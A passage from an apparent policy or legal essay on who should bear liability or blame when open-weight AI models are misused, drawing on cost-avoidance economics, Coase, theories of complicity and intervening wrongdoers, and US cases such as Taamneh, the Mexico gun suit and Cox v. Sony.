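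A compute provider can check who its customers are. In January 2026, the United States made such checks a condition of some chip exports to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company that receives the chips to screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the machines remotely. These checks can expose a smuggler or a banned company, but they would rarely catch an ordinary customer running a small harmful fine-tune.

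For an honest fine-tuner, the sensible precaution is to repeat the original safety tests after changing the model.

Sometimes a business further along the supply chain can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes making AI providers liable for their users' breaches of securities law, argues that a brokerage using a general AI model can prevent such breaches at lower cost than the model's developer, since it has compliance staff and knows the rules. That reasoning is persuasive for harms that depend on context, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses a model in order to break the law. The potential victim may also be well placed to prevent harm, for instance when a software company can fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. *Mapping AI Policy* advises governments to strengthen defences where they can, partly because restricting attackers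 is difficult. A deterrer that looks only for someone to punish could overlook this option.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse of a new open-weight model would cause $10 million of expected harm, and that three parties could each take one precaution. The developer could spend $2 million to filter its data, which would prevent 60% of the harm. The host could spend $0.5 million to screen uploads, which would prevent 40%. The compute provider could spend $3 million to check its customers, which would prevent 10%.

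| Precautions taken | Cost | Harm remaining | Total cost to society | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Developer only | $2m | $4m | $6m | $4m |
| Host only | $0.5m | $6m | $6.5m | $3.5m |
| Compute provider only | $3m | $9m | $12m | −$2m |
| Developer and host | $2.5m | $2.4m | $4.9m | $5.1m |
| All three | $5.5m | $2.16m | $7.66m | $2.34m |

The compute provider should not be punished, because its checks cost three times as much as the harm they prevent. Which of the other two is cheapest depends on the measure. The host spends about 13 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents and the developer spends 33 cents, but the developer prevents enough additional harm that its net saving is larger.

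A deterrer that threatened only the cheapest avoider would probably choose the developer and save a net $4 million. If the two precautions work independently, threatening the host as well would prevent 40% of the $4 million in harm that remains after filtering. That is $1.6 million of harm prevented at a cost of $0.5 million, which raises the net saving to $5.1 million. Hand's formula gives the same result when the court applies it to each party in turn and counts as P × L only the harm that the party's own precaution would prevent.

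### Why free downloads defeat bargaining

In principle, the deterrer could threaten only one of these parties and let that party pay the others to take precautions. If the developer alone were liable for the harm, it would still owe $4 million after filtering. The host's screening would cut that by $1.6 million, so the developer would pay the host the $0.5 million that screening costs. If the host alone were liable, it would owe $6 million after screening. Filtering would cut that by $3.6 million, so the host would pay the developer the $2 million that filtering costs. Under either rule, the developer filters and the host screens.

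In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) imagined a rancher whose third steer would destroy $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs $3 in damages. If not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher to give it up, and keeping it means forgoing that money. The steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd will be the same size whether or not the rancher is liable. In Medema's (2020) careful modern version, rational parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result whoever starts with the legal rights. The result will be the same each time only if further conditions hold, including that people's wealth doesn't limit how much they can offer for what they value.

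Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" because the parties have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. A company selling access to a closed model can do most of this. It knows who is paying, can charge more for a risky use, and can ask a business customer for an indemnity, a promise to cover any losses that the customer causes. Williams and colleagues point out that a contract between a developer and someone who modifies its model can change which of them bears the risk of liability.

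A free, anonymous download prevents every step of this process. The developer doesn't know who is downloading the model and doesn't negotiate with them, so it can't learn what they intend. The model is free for everyone, so the developer can't charge more when the danger is greater. Even if a licence makes users promise to cover the developer's losses, that promise is worthless when the developer doesn't know who they are, and it can't inspect what happens on their computers. Adding these steps would also be impractical. If each of GLM-5.3's roughly 410,000 first-month downloads had required a $50 negotiation, the total cost would have been about $20 million, twice the harm in the example.

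The victims can't bargain either. The colleague in the image-abuse case didn't know the model existed, and probably could not have afforded to pay its developer to withhold it.

A developer, a large host and a cloud company can still bargain, because they know who the others are and already sign contracts, so they could arrange the kind of deal in the example. Bargaining breaks down mainly with the fine-tuner, the user and the victim. Coase concluded that where bargaining is too expensive, the law's initial choice of who is liable affects the outcome, because nobody will correct it afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a corresponding lesson from the economics of accident law, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them encourages it to spend too little on prevention.

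Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away doesn't excuse a developer from taking ordinary care, even though the gift may do a great deal of good. A developer might object that they shouldn't have to pay for what strangers do with a free model. Choi compares this objection to the discredited doctrine that charities could not be liable for the harm they did. Ordinary care matters especially here because a developer who gives a model away has no chance to collect money for later accidents or to turn away a dangerous customer.

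### Unknown costs and unwilling fine-tuners

The example assumes figures that no one choosing whom to punish will have. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that this defeats the whole approach. He argued that when technology is changing, courts can't know social costs or identify who could avoid the harm at a lower cost, so he preferred to make whoever caused the harm pay, however reasonably they had behaved. His objection applies well to open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

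Rizzo's alternative is hard to apply to a chain in which four parties all contributed to the harm. The deterrer may also need less precision than the objection implies. In the example, a small error can reverse the ranking, because the developer's net saving falls below the host's if filtering prevents less than 55% of the harm instead of 60%. But filtering is worth its cost if it prevents more than 20% of the harm on its own, and screening is worth its cost if it prevents more than 5%. A deterrer can therefore be fairly confident that both precautions are worthwhile without knowing which is better. This is another reason to test each precaution separately rather than spend much effort finding the best one.

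Judging how the precautions interact is harder. If screening catches only misuse that filtering would have prevented anyway, using both prevents 60% of the harm and saves $3.5 million, less than filtering alone would save. If the two stop entirely different kinds of misuse, they prevent all the harm and save $7.5 million. The $5.1 million figure assumes that the two work independently, which may not hold. Filtering and prompt screening probably complement each other, since filtering removes knowledge from the model and screening can catch what a user tries to supply. Two filters that look for the same keywords would overlap almost completely. One party's precautions can also depend on the other's. For example, a host may relax its screening because it believes the developer has already dealt with the danger.

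A malicious fine-tuner could have prevented the harm it caused at a lower cost than any other party. Leaving the model alone would have cost it nothing, since the law has no reason to count its lost enjoyment or profit. But Calabresi and Hirschoff's test also depends on who is in a position to act on the cost comparison, and for deterrence to work, that party must be willing to act when threatened. An anonymous or penniless fine-tuner may have little to fear. Suppose threats would dissuade one in twenty such people, and that those dissuaded would otherwise have caused 5% of the harm. The threats would then save $0.5 million, before subtracting the cost of investigators. Threatening the developer would save $4 million if it complied. But if the developer were abroad and there were only a one-in-eight chance that it would comply, the expected saving would also be $0.5 million.

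## Whether a later wrongdoer relieves those who made the harm possible

A party that could easily have prevented a crime may still not deserve punishment for it. If a deterrer threatens a developer over what somebody did with its model, the developer will probably answer that the criminal chose to commit the crime. Philosophers and legal theorists were arguing over this defence long before open-weight models existed. Their answers affect which parties a deterrer can fairly punish, as opposed to regulating them or making them pay for damage.

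### Why the last wrongdoer might bear all the responsibility

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a version of this view in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?*, a 1981 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. Gewirth imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his own mother to death. He thought Abrams must refuse, but he had to explain why Abrams would not be responsible for thousands of deaths. Abrams's lack of intent is not enough to excuse him, because a manufacturer who knowingly puts a carcinogen in food is responsible for the resulting deaths without intending them. The fact that he only lets people die is not enough either, because someone who could save a drowning man by throwing him a rope has a duty to throw it.

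On Gewirth's account, the terrorists' own decision relieves Abrams of moral responsibility. Under his *principle of the intervening action*, person A is not morally responsible for a harm if person B acts after A, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth reasons that B's act is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs. He applied the principle to Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth held King's opponents responsible instead.

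The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré reached a similar result by studying how people ordinarily talk about causes. Every event depends on many conditions, and in *Causation in the Law* (1959) they asked why people call only some of them causes. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) identifies two main patterns in their answer. People pick out whatever is abnormal, so they attribute a house fire to a short circuit and not to the oxygen in the air. They also give special weight to free and deliberate human acts. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) discusses an example in which one person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and another, acting independently, pours petrol on the dying flames. Hart and Honoré say that the second person caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act that exploits a situation created by someone else breaks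 the causal chain back to whoever created it.

The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams gave this view a moral basis. He argued that the law should treat each adult's will as the source of that adult's behaviour, so responsibility shifts from whoever acted earlier to the person who knowingly commits the crime. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) traces the idea to philosophers who believed that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be someone else's act.

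The appeal to ordinary judgment is weaker as a moral argument. Summers finds support for both of Hart and Honoré's patterns in later psychological experiments, but he reads their theory as explaining how judges reason, not justifying it. Hart and Honoré accepted that people who understood these habits of thought might no longer want to follow them.

They also made an exception for opportunities that people are known to exploit often. If someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and a thief takes it, the owner's carelessness is still a cause of the loss. The exception could cover a developer that releases an image model without safeguards when people have already used similar models for sexual abuse. It would be harder to apply to GLM-5.3's hacking ability, since a month after the release Lambert could find no serious attack publicly attributed to the model.

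### Why the earlier party may still share it

Abrams and King did not give the wrongdoers the means to do harm; the terrorists, for example, already had their bomb. Gewirth's reason for relieving the earlier party is less convincing in an open-weight chain, where the user's act is sufficient for the harm only because somebody has supplied the model.

The principle also gives odd results when the earlier party could easily have avoided the harm. In *Gewirth's absolutism* (2007), Green imagines that the terrorists had demanded only Abrams's hat. If he refused and they destroyed the city, the principle would still make only the terrorists responsible, yet most people would think Abrams had behaved terribly. Gewirth accepted part of this point, since he thought it obviously right to break a minor promise to stop someone from killing hostages. What a party should have done therefore depends partly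 on what it would have had to give up. A developer might have had to accept a month's delay or abandon an entire product.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the idea that an act can belong to only one person. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he thought that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and that the more predictable the later act is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection between the first person and the harm. He also thought that if the second person needed only a slight stimulus to act, their own character explains most of what they did.

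These two considerations conflict when a developer releases a model. Publishing weights doesn't push anyone into crime, so the criminal's character explains most of the decision to commit one. But a large release can make it almost certain that somebody will. Suppose that one download in 100,000 goes to a person who will misuse the model, and that the downloads are independent. With 410,000 downloads, about the number GLM-5.3 had in its first month, the chance of at least one misuse is

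1 − (1 − 0.00001)^410,000 ≈ 98%.

The developer can be confident that any particular downloader is harmless and still know that the release will probably help a criminal.

A party that foresees a harm has a reason not to do what would lead to it. The guilt of a criminal who misuses a model doesn't cancel the developer's reason, though other reasons may outweigh it, such as the value of open models to people defending computer systems.

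Blaming the criminal also does not leave less blame for everyone else. If two hunters independently shoot and kill the same person at the same moment, each is responsible for the death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005). Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin similarly argue in *On complicity and compromise* (2017) that people who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility for the result. The law can divide compensation, however, because a victim's loss is a fixed amount.

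In another case from Hart and Honoré, someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open, and a boy pretending to be the lift operator invites a visitor to step in. They argue that the boy's trick means the negligence did not cause the injury. Lipton agrees that we would blame the boy, and perhaps not hold the negligent person responsible, but thinks the open shaft was still a cause.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Williams held the last free actor responsible *along with his accomplices*, and treated aiding a crime as a separate basis for liability. So someone who thinks a user's choice breaks the causal chain can still blame a developer for helping, or for taking an unreasonable risk.

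### How to grade the enablers

How much blame an enabler deserves depends partly on its role. A person *does* harm by injuring the victim directly, *enables* it by supplying something that another person uses to cause the injury, and *fails to prevent* it by not stopping something they could have stopped. Other things being equal, most people consider doing harm the worst of the three, and think that the duty to prevent harm weakens as acting requires more sacrifice. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes more finely between enabling, facilitating and condoning. *An ethical defense of safer supply* explains these terms: enabling a harm means contributing a key ingredient, facilitating it means making it more likely, and condoning it means endorsing it. A repository that promotes an abuse model on its front page might do all three.

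The other distinction concerns the party's state of mind. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* separates the effects a person acts to bring about from side effects the person merely expects. A rough test is whether the party would think its plan had failed if nobody misused the model. The fine-tuner in the image-abuse case would think so, but the developer would be relieved. A party that takes a risk of misuse without expecting it is usually less culpable than one that knows misuse will follow, and a party with no reason to suspect misuse is not culpable at all.

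In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) puts most weight on whether a person joins in. He wanted to explain how people can be responsible for collective harms that no individual controlled. His Complicity Principle, quoted by Pauer-Studer (2018) in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, holds anyone who intentionally participates in others' wrongdoing accountable for what they do together, regardless of how much difference that person made. If one friend buys the wine and another the cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", and Kutz thinks members of a group share its wrongs in the same way.

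Kutz uses a bank robbery to show how far the principle extends. A driver knows he is helping with a robbery, but not that the target is a bank. A gun dealer sells the robbers a shotgun without checking the buyer's police record. The principle applies to the driver because he has joined the robbers' project. The dealer was careless but did not join the project, so blaming him requires a different principle. Most developers are more like the dealer.

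Kutz's principle is more useful for judging people inside an organisation. He considers an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also uses them in land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because he keeps working for the company, even if he doubts its aims. An employee who prepares a model for release after seeing alarming test results might likewise be complicit in the release. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, since people can sincerely convince themselves that their job has nothing to do with the harm. She would ask instead whether that description of the job makes sense, given the organisation's rules and aims.

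Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is more useful for judging separate companies because it doesn't require a joint project. A party is complicit if it contributes voluntarily to someone else's wrong and knows both that it is contributing and that the conduct is wrong. Culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that the party should have corrected, counts as knowledge. The amount of blame then depends on four factors:

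blame = f(badness of the main wrong, responsibility for one's own act, size of the contribution, shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely the party acted and what it knew. The size of the contribution depends on, among other things, how central it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the party could reverse it. *What is complicity?*, a summary of the scheme, gives the example of a bank teller coerced by robbers. The teller contributes to the robbery but isn't responsible for doing so, and therefore deserves no blame. A party that doesn't share the criminal's purpose can still deserve blame if the other factors are present.

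These factors are easier to use for comparing parties than for calculating a sentence. People also disagree about how much less blame a helper deserves than the main wrongdoer. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* observes that conventional medical ethics often discounts a doctor's complicity heavily, and argues that the discount may be too large.

### Four parties, judged by four theories

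The table shows how each theory treats four parties when a user later deliberately commits a crime: a developer that releases a model after its own tests show that a hostile fine-tuner could make it dangerous, a fine-tuner who builds a tool for making abusive images, a repository that keeps a harmful file after someone reports it, and a compute provider that rents out chips without knowing what the customer is doing.

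| Party | Gewirth | Hart and Honoré | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that released after a warning | Not responsible for the crime | Not a cause, unless people often exploit such releases | Probably not a participant in the crime | Complicit, without a shared purpose |
| Fine-tuner who built the abuse tool | Probably responsible, because it intended the harm | A cause if it acted with the user or people often exploit such tools | A participant if it shared a project with users | Highly complicit |
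| Repository that kept the file | Not responsible for the crime, but may have a duty to remove the file | Same test as for the developer | Probably not a participant in the crime | Complicit once it knows |
| Compute provider that knew nothing | Not responsible | Not a cause | Not a participant | Not complicit, unless its ignorance was culpable |

The theories largely agree about the fine-tuner and the compute provider. At the end of his essay, Gewirth applies his principle only to harms that a person foresees but does not directly intend. Without that limit, it would relieve even the fine-tuner, because the user still has to decide to make the pictures. Hart and Honoré's formula is less clear if the fine-tuner uploads the tool anonymously and never deals with a user. In that case, it makes sense to follow the courts that, according to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, treat intended consequences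 as "never too remote". Someone trying to bring about a harm already has a decisive reason not to act, however many other people's choices the plan depends on.

The compute provider lacks both knowledge and purpose, since a harmful fine-tune can be too small for it to notice. Its position would change if it ignored a specific warning or skipped a check it had a duty to make, like the gun dealer in Kutz's example.

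The theories differ mainly on the developer and the repository. Lepora and Goodin's account fits the developer better because the warning gave it the knowledge that makes supplying a dangerous tool wrong. They also count culpable ignorance, which matters for deterrence because if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not running the tests. How much blame the developer deserves would still depend on how serious the warning was, how it responded, and how much good the release was likely to do.

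The repository's responsibility begins when it has enough information to recognise the problem. Before that, it may be no more culpable than the compute provider. Afterwards, keeping the file available is more than a failure to rescue someone, because the repository's machines continue to supply new copies. Removing the file usually takes little effort and reverses part of the repository's contribution. A vague or malicious complaint doesn't give the repository the same knowledge as a victim's detailed report, and the repository needs time to check the complaints it receives.

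None of these theories relieves a developer of responsibility merely because a well-meaning fine-tuner weakened the safeguards by accident. That fine-tuner didn't make an informed choice to cause harm, so the developer would need a different defence, such as that it could not have foreseen the problem.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

An enabler may also argue that the criminal could have obtained the same thing elsewhere. This argument matters when a deterrer estimates how much harm the enabler added, but it is a weaker defence against blame. In an example from *An ethical defense of safer supply*, Red sells Pat a gun and Pat murders Zed with it. On Mellema's analysis, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought a gun from someone else, because Red contributed a key ingredient.

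Judging each party only by the difference it made can excuse them all, as with the ten repositories that host the same file. Kutz set out to solve this problem. Lepora and Goodin discuss a wartime firebombing with so many pilots that the result might have been the same if any one of them had been ill. The pilots' acts together made up the firebombing, so each pilot contributed to the wrong even if none was indispensable.

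Lepora and Goodin's measure of centrality gives replaceability some weight but does not make it a complete excuse. It counts how many of the possible ways for the wrong to happen require the contribution. If an abuser could build the same tool from any one of ten base models, each model is necessary in one of the ten ways. Each release is much less central than it would be if only one model were suitable, but it still matters.

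The defence usually depends on a prediction too. In the earlier example, a release adds $30 million of expected harm if no rival publishes a similar model. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish one on the same day, in which case its own release adds nothing. The release then adds an expected 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million, of harm, which is still a substantial reason not to release the model.

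The argument is stronger when the replacement would be worse. If a developer could show that its carefully filtered model draws people away from an unfiltered one, it would be claiming that its release reduces harm, which is a better justification than saying it makes no difference.

### Whether deterrence can justify undeserved punishment

Punishing a blameless party might still prevent harm. Suppose a $5 million fine on a cloud company that knew nothing of the harm would scare other providers into running checks that cost $1 million and prevent $20 million of harm. Someone who judged punishments only by their results would have a strong reason to impose the fine.

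Gewirth describes a more limited use of deterrence, in which a state may punish only people who deserve it for crimes they have committed, but can consider the deterrent effect within that limit. The state could therefore pursue a culpable developer instead of an equally culpable host because punishing the developer would prevent more harm. It could not punish the blameless cloud company, or give a slightly careless repository the sentence that a missing fine-tuner deserves.

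This limit is worth keeping. Punishment condemns the person who receives it, and it is unfair to condemn someone for a choice they never made. A penalty also doesn't encourage care if people can't avoid it by being careful. The law professor Daryl Levinson has defended some sanctions on people who weren't individually at fault, arguing that members of a group can control one another, but a compute provider has little control over an anonymous customer.

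Civil liability does not always require blame, because its main purpose is to compensate victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsibility for causing harm from responsibility for bearing the risk of it. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did nothing wrong. A legislature could similarly make developers bear some of the cost of misuse as a condition of releasing powerful models. This would not imply that the developers were criminals, provided the payments reflected victims' losses. If a court ordered a developer to pay many times the loss to make an example of it, the payment would be a punishment and should require culpability.

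Regulation doesn't require a past wrong. A government can require an innocent compute provider to check its customers and keep records to prevent future harm. If the provider ignores the rule, it commits a wrong of its own, whatever a customer does later. The law already punishes unlawful possession of a firearm even when nobody uses the gun. A deterrer can avoid much of the dispute about intervening wrongdoers by penalising a developer for releasing a model without required tests, rather than for the attack that followed. The rule has to be in force before the release, and the penalty should reflect the seriousness of the breach. If the penalty reflects the full damage from the attack, the deterrer will again have to show why the developer should answer for the attacker's choice.

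## What the law requires before an enabler can be punished

An enabler can deserve blame for helping a criminal and still not be legally liable to the victim. There are three main ways to penalise an enabler under American and British law. A victim can sue it for its own carelessness, a victim or prosecutor can accuse it of helping the criminal, or a legislature can impose a specific duty and punish any breach. These methods differ most in what the victim or the state has to prove about the enabler's state of mind.

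### Carelessness with a criminal in between

In a negligence claim, an injured person can recover money from someone who owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a harm that was not too remote. Hand's formula is one way to judge what care is reasonable. The other elements are harder to prove when a third party committed the crime that led to the harm.

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers usually owe a duty of care. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily must take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan takes this to include conduct that enables a criminal, and cites a 2008 case in which the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against its theft and criminal use. Courts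 sometimes make exceptions on grounds of policy or fairness, but they often refuse when a stolen dangerous object causes severe and easily foreseeable harm. A developer that publishes weights hands them over deliberately, so it has even more reason to expect misuse. But open models, unlike stolen anthrax, also benefit the public, and a court might make an exception to protect those benefits.

The general duty covers physical harm. Courts are much less willing to award negligence damages for purely financial or emotional losses. This is a problem for victims of the two misuses described earlier, because a cyberattack usually causes financial loss and the colleague in the image-abuse case suffers distress. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to such losses when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. This extension might still not help a victim if the model only carried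 out a criminal's instructions.

*Proximate cause* is the requirement that the harm be closely enough connected to the defendant's carelessness. Under an older Restatement, if conduct was careless because a crime was likely, the crime does not relieve the careless party of liability. Hart and Honoré made a similar exception for the unlocked car. When Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over cartel violence, an appeals court found that the manufacturers' actions were a proximate cause of Mexico's injuries, even though the guns had passed through several other hands, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court later rejected the suit on a different ground.

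The victim must also prove *factual cause*, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In the earlier example, the first downloadable hacking model raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 4%. If an attack then occurs, the chance that the release made the difference is

(4% − 1%) ÷ 4% = 75%.

That would meet the civil standard of more likely than not. The tenth comparable model, which raised the chance from 3.9% to 4%, accounts for only 2.5% of the risk, so a victim suing its developer would lose. If ten releases each added 0.3 percentage points, each would account for 7.5%, and the victim could lose against every developer even though together they account for 75%. Courts have occasionally avoided this result. In lawsuits over DES, a drug whose victims often could not identify the manufacturer, some courts let them recover from manufacturers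 according to market share.

A court would normally want evidence about the particular attack, not just these averages. With open weights there may be none, because nobody logs what users do on their own computers. Ramakrishnan points out that this lack of evidence gives developers a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive, since choosing the riskier form without a good reason may be careless.

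A victim who can show that the attacker used the model still has to connect the attack to what the developer did wrong. If the developer skipped a safety test, for instance, the victim must show that the test would have led the developer to withhold or change the model. The law professor Gabriel Weil considers this obstacle a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when they have strong evidence of carelessness. In a 1998 case, Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

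Robert Rabin's 1999 article *Enabling Torts* named this family of claims, which includes cases against car owners who leave their keys in the ignition and people who lend a car to a dangerous driver. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky objected in 2009 that the Restatement (Third) had turned such cases into a general rule. They argued that courts treat a duty to guard against other people's wrongdoing as exceptional, and that foreseeability alone does not create one.

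This disagreement matters most for ordinary, general-purpose models. If Goldberg and Zipursky are right, a victim needs some special reason why the developer owed a duty, such as the unusual danger of what it released. The hacking ability of a model like GLM-5.3 might be reason enough, as the danger of anthrax was, but a writing assistant's ability to polish a fraudster's emails probably would not be. Under the Restatement's approach, both developers would ordinarily owe a duty if they created a risk of physical harm, and the dispute would be over whether they had taken reasonable care.

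### Helping the criminal

Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a wrong. An accomplice is liable for that wrong as well as for its own conduct, so courts require more than carelessness. In three recent cases, the US Supreme Court made it very difficult to prove aiding and abetting, or its copyright equivalent, against a company that supplies the general public.

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms. They sued under a statute that imposes liability for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family had adequately alleged that the companies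 knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but not that they had consciously taken part in the attack. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family could not identify any duty to cut off customers who used the service for crime.

The justices set no fixed threshold. Judges weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. They also consider the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and whether the defendant was present.

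In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against seven gun manufacturers. Mexico alleged that the companies knew some dealers sold guns illegally to traffickers but kept supplying the market. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on a legal blog, reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court. She accepted that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not named the dishonest dealers or shown that the manufacturers could usually identify them. The companies' failure to make serial numbers harder to remove did not make them liable either.

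Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found criminally responsible in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales supplied one small-town doctor with 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine over a year. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

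In the third case, the company had received far more specific warnings than the gun manufacturers had. Over roughly two years, Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to pirate music. Sony and other copyright owners pointed out that in that time Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy identified. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion.

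In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' piracy. Seven of them held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the piracy and doing too little to stop it is not enough to make a provider liable.

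Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this rule too narrow. Under the majority's approach, she wrote, a provider could without liability sell a connection to a customer who admitted that a competitor had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have let courts infer intent when a supplier is virtually certain that a particular person will use its help to do wrong. But she agreed that Cox should win, because the notices identified only connections, not the people using them, and a household or a coffee shop's customers might share one connection.

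### What the three cases mean for an AI supply chain

A host or compute provider that knows only in general that some customers commit crimes will rarely be an accomplice. A repository that stores millions of models on the same terms for everyone resembles the social media companies in *Taamneh*. A chip manufacturer that sells through distributors resembles the gun manufacturers, and so does a base developer whose model reaches a criminal through a fine-tuner and a host. Kagan's reasoning about serial numbers suggests that a developer does not become an accomplice merely by leaving out a safeguard that would have been harder to remove.

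Special treatment could change this. If police warned a cloud company that a customer was running an abuse site, and the company then offered that customer a discount on more machines, the case would look much more like *Direct Sales*. A repository that advertised a model for making abusive images would also be doing more than storing a file.

An inference host is more exposed to liability than Cox because it can often see what an individual account requests. If it knows that a customer is making abusive images and keeps serving them, it has the specific knowledge that Cox lacked. A court following Sotomayor's approach could infer that the host intended to help. The majority's stricter rule would protect the host in a copyright case, but it doesn't determine how state courts must treat other wrongs. A malicious fine-tuner is even more exposed, especially if its model has no substantial lawful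 use and it advertises the abusive use.

These rules can reward a company for not checking what it hosts or who uses it. A host that keeps no records is less likely to learn which customers are criminals. The justices in *Taamneh* also noted that nothing suggested the platforms had carefully screened content before users uploaded it. A host that reviews and approves each model may therefore gain knowledge that a less careful competitor avoids.

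None of the three decisions settles whether a company can be liable for *carelessly* making a crime easier. Mexico had to allege complicity because a federal statute that applies only to the gun industry protects manufacturers from most negligence suits over criminal misuse. Jackson wrote separately in the gun case that Congress wanted legislatures, not courts, to decide what duties gun companies have. A deterrer that wants hosts to act on what they know has a similar reason to ask a legislature for a clear rule.

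### Free models and the law of defective products

As described earlier, Choi rejects the idea that developers deserve more protection because they give their models away. Choi also thinks many critics of open models focus on the wrong issue when they argue that these models don't deserve to be called open source. In Choi's view, the duty of care is the same whatever the label, so a victim gains nothing by proving that a developer kept its training data secret.

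The comparison with charities answers only part of a developer's defence. When a charitable hospital injures a patient, its own staff do the harm, whereas a developer can argue that the harm was done by a criminal it has never met. Even without an immunity, the victim must still prove duty and causation. The public benefits of a release also still affect what precautions a reasonable developer would take.

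Free release does matter under product liability law, which sometimes imposes strict liability for defective products but applies only to parties in the business of selling or distributing products. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023, a California court ruled that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims continue. In 2025, a Florida federal judge treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide.

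Even if courts decide that AI models are products, Ramakrishnan thinks a developer who releases weights without a commercial motive almost certainly falls outside this law. A company that gives away a model to sell more of something else, such as cloud computing, might fall within it. A deterrer would therefore have to examine why each developer released its model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses software directly.

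Ramakrishnan also objects that if product liability covered free releases, a hobbyist who put a defective free model into a small app could be liable along with the original developer, because product liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. Courts have justified this rule partly because a distributor may be the only party a victim can reach. That reason might apply to the hobbyist if the developer were abroad, but other reasons, such as a distributor's ability to press the manufacturer for a safer product, would not.

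Another objection to product liability is that its test for defective designs may not suit AI models. In a typical California design-defect case, jurors consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. Developers choose a model's standing instructions, but they don't design its weights. If the real complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking jurors about alternative designs could confuse them. Catherine Sharkey, a leading supporter of product liability for AI, argues that victims can use a developer's choices about data and testing to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks negligence law addresses those choices more directly.

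It is safer for a victim to plead both and rely mainly on negligence against a non-commercial developer. This approach has a serious drawback, because the threat of a lawsuit can discourage developers from running tests that a victim might use against them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event cannot replace regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before release.

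### Section 230 and the First Amendment

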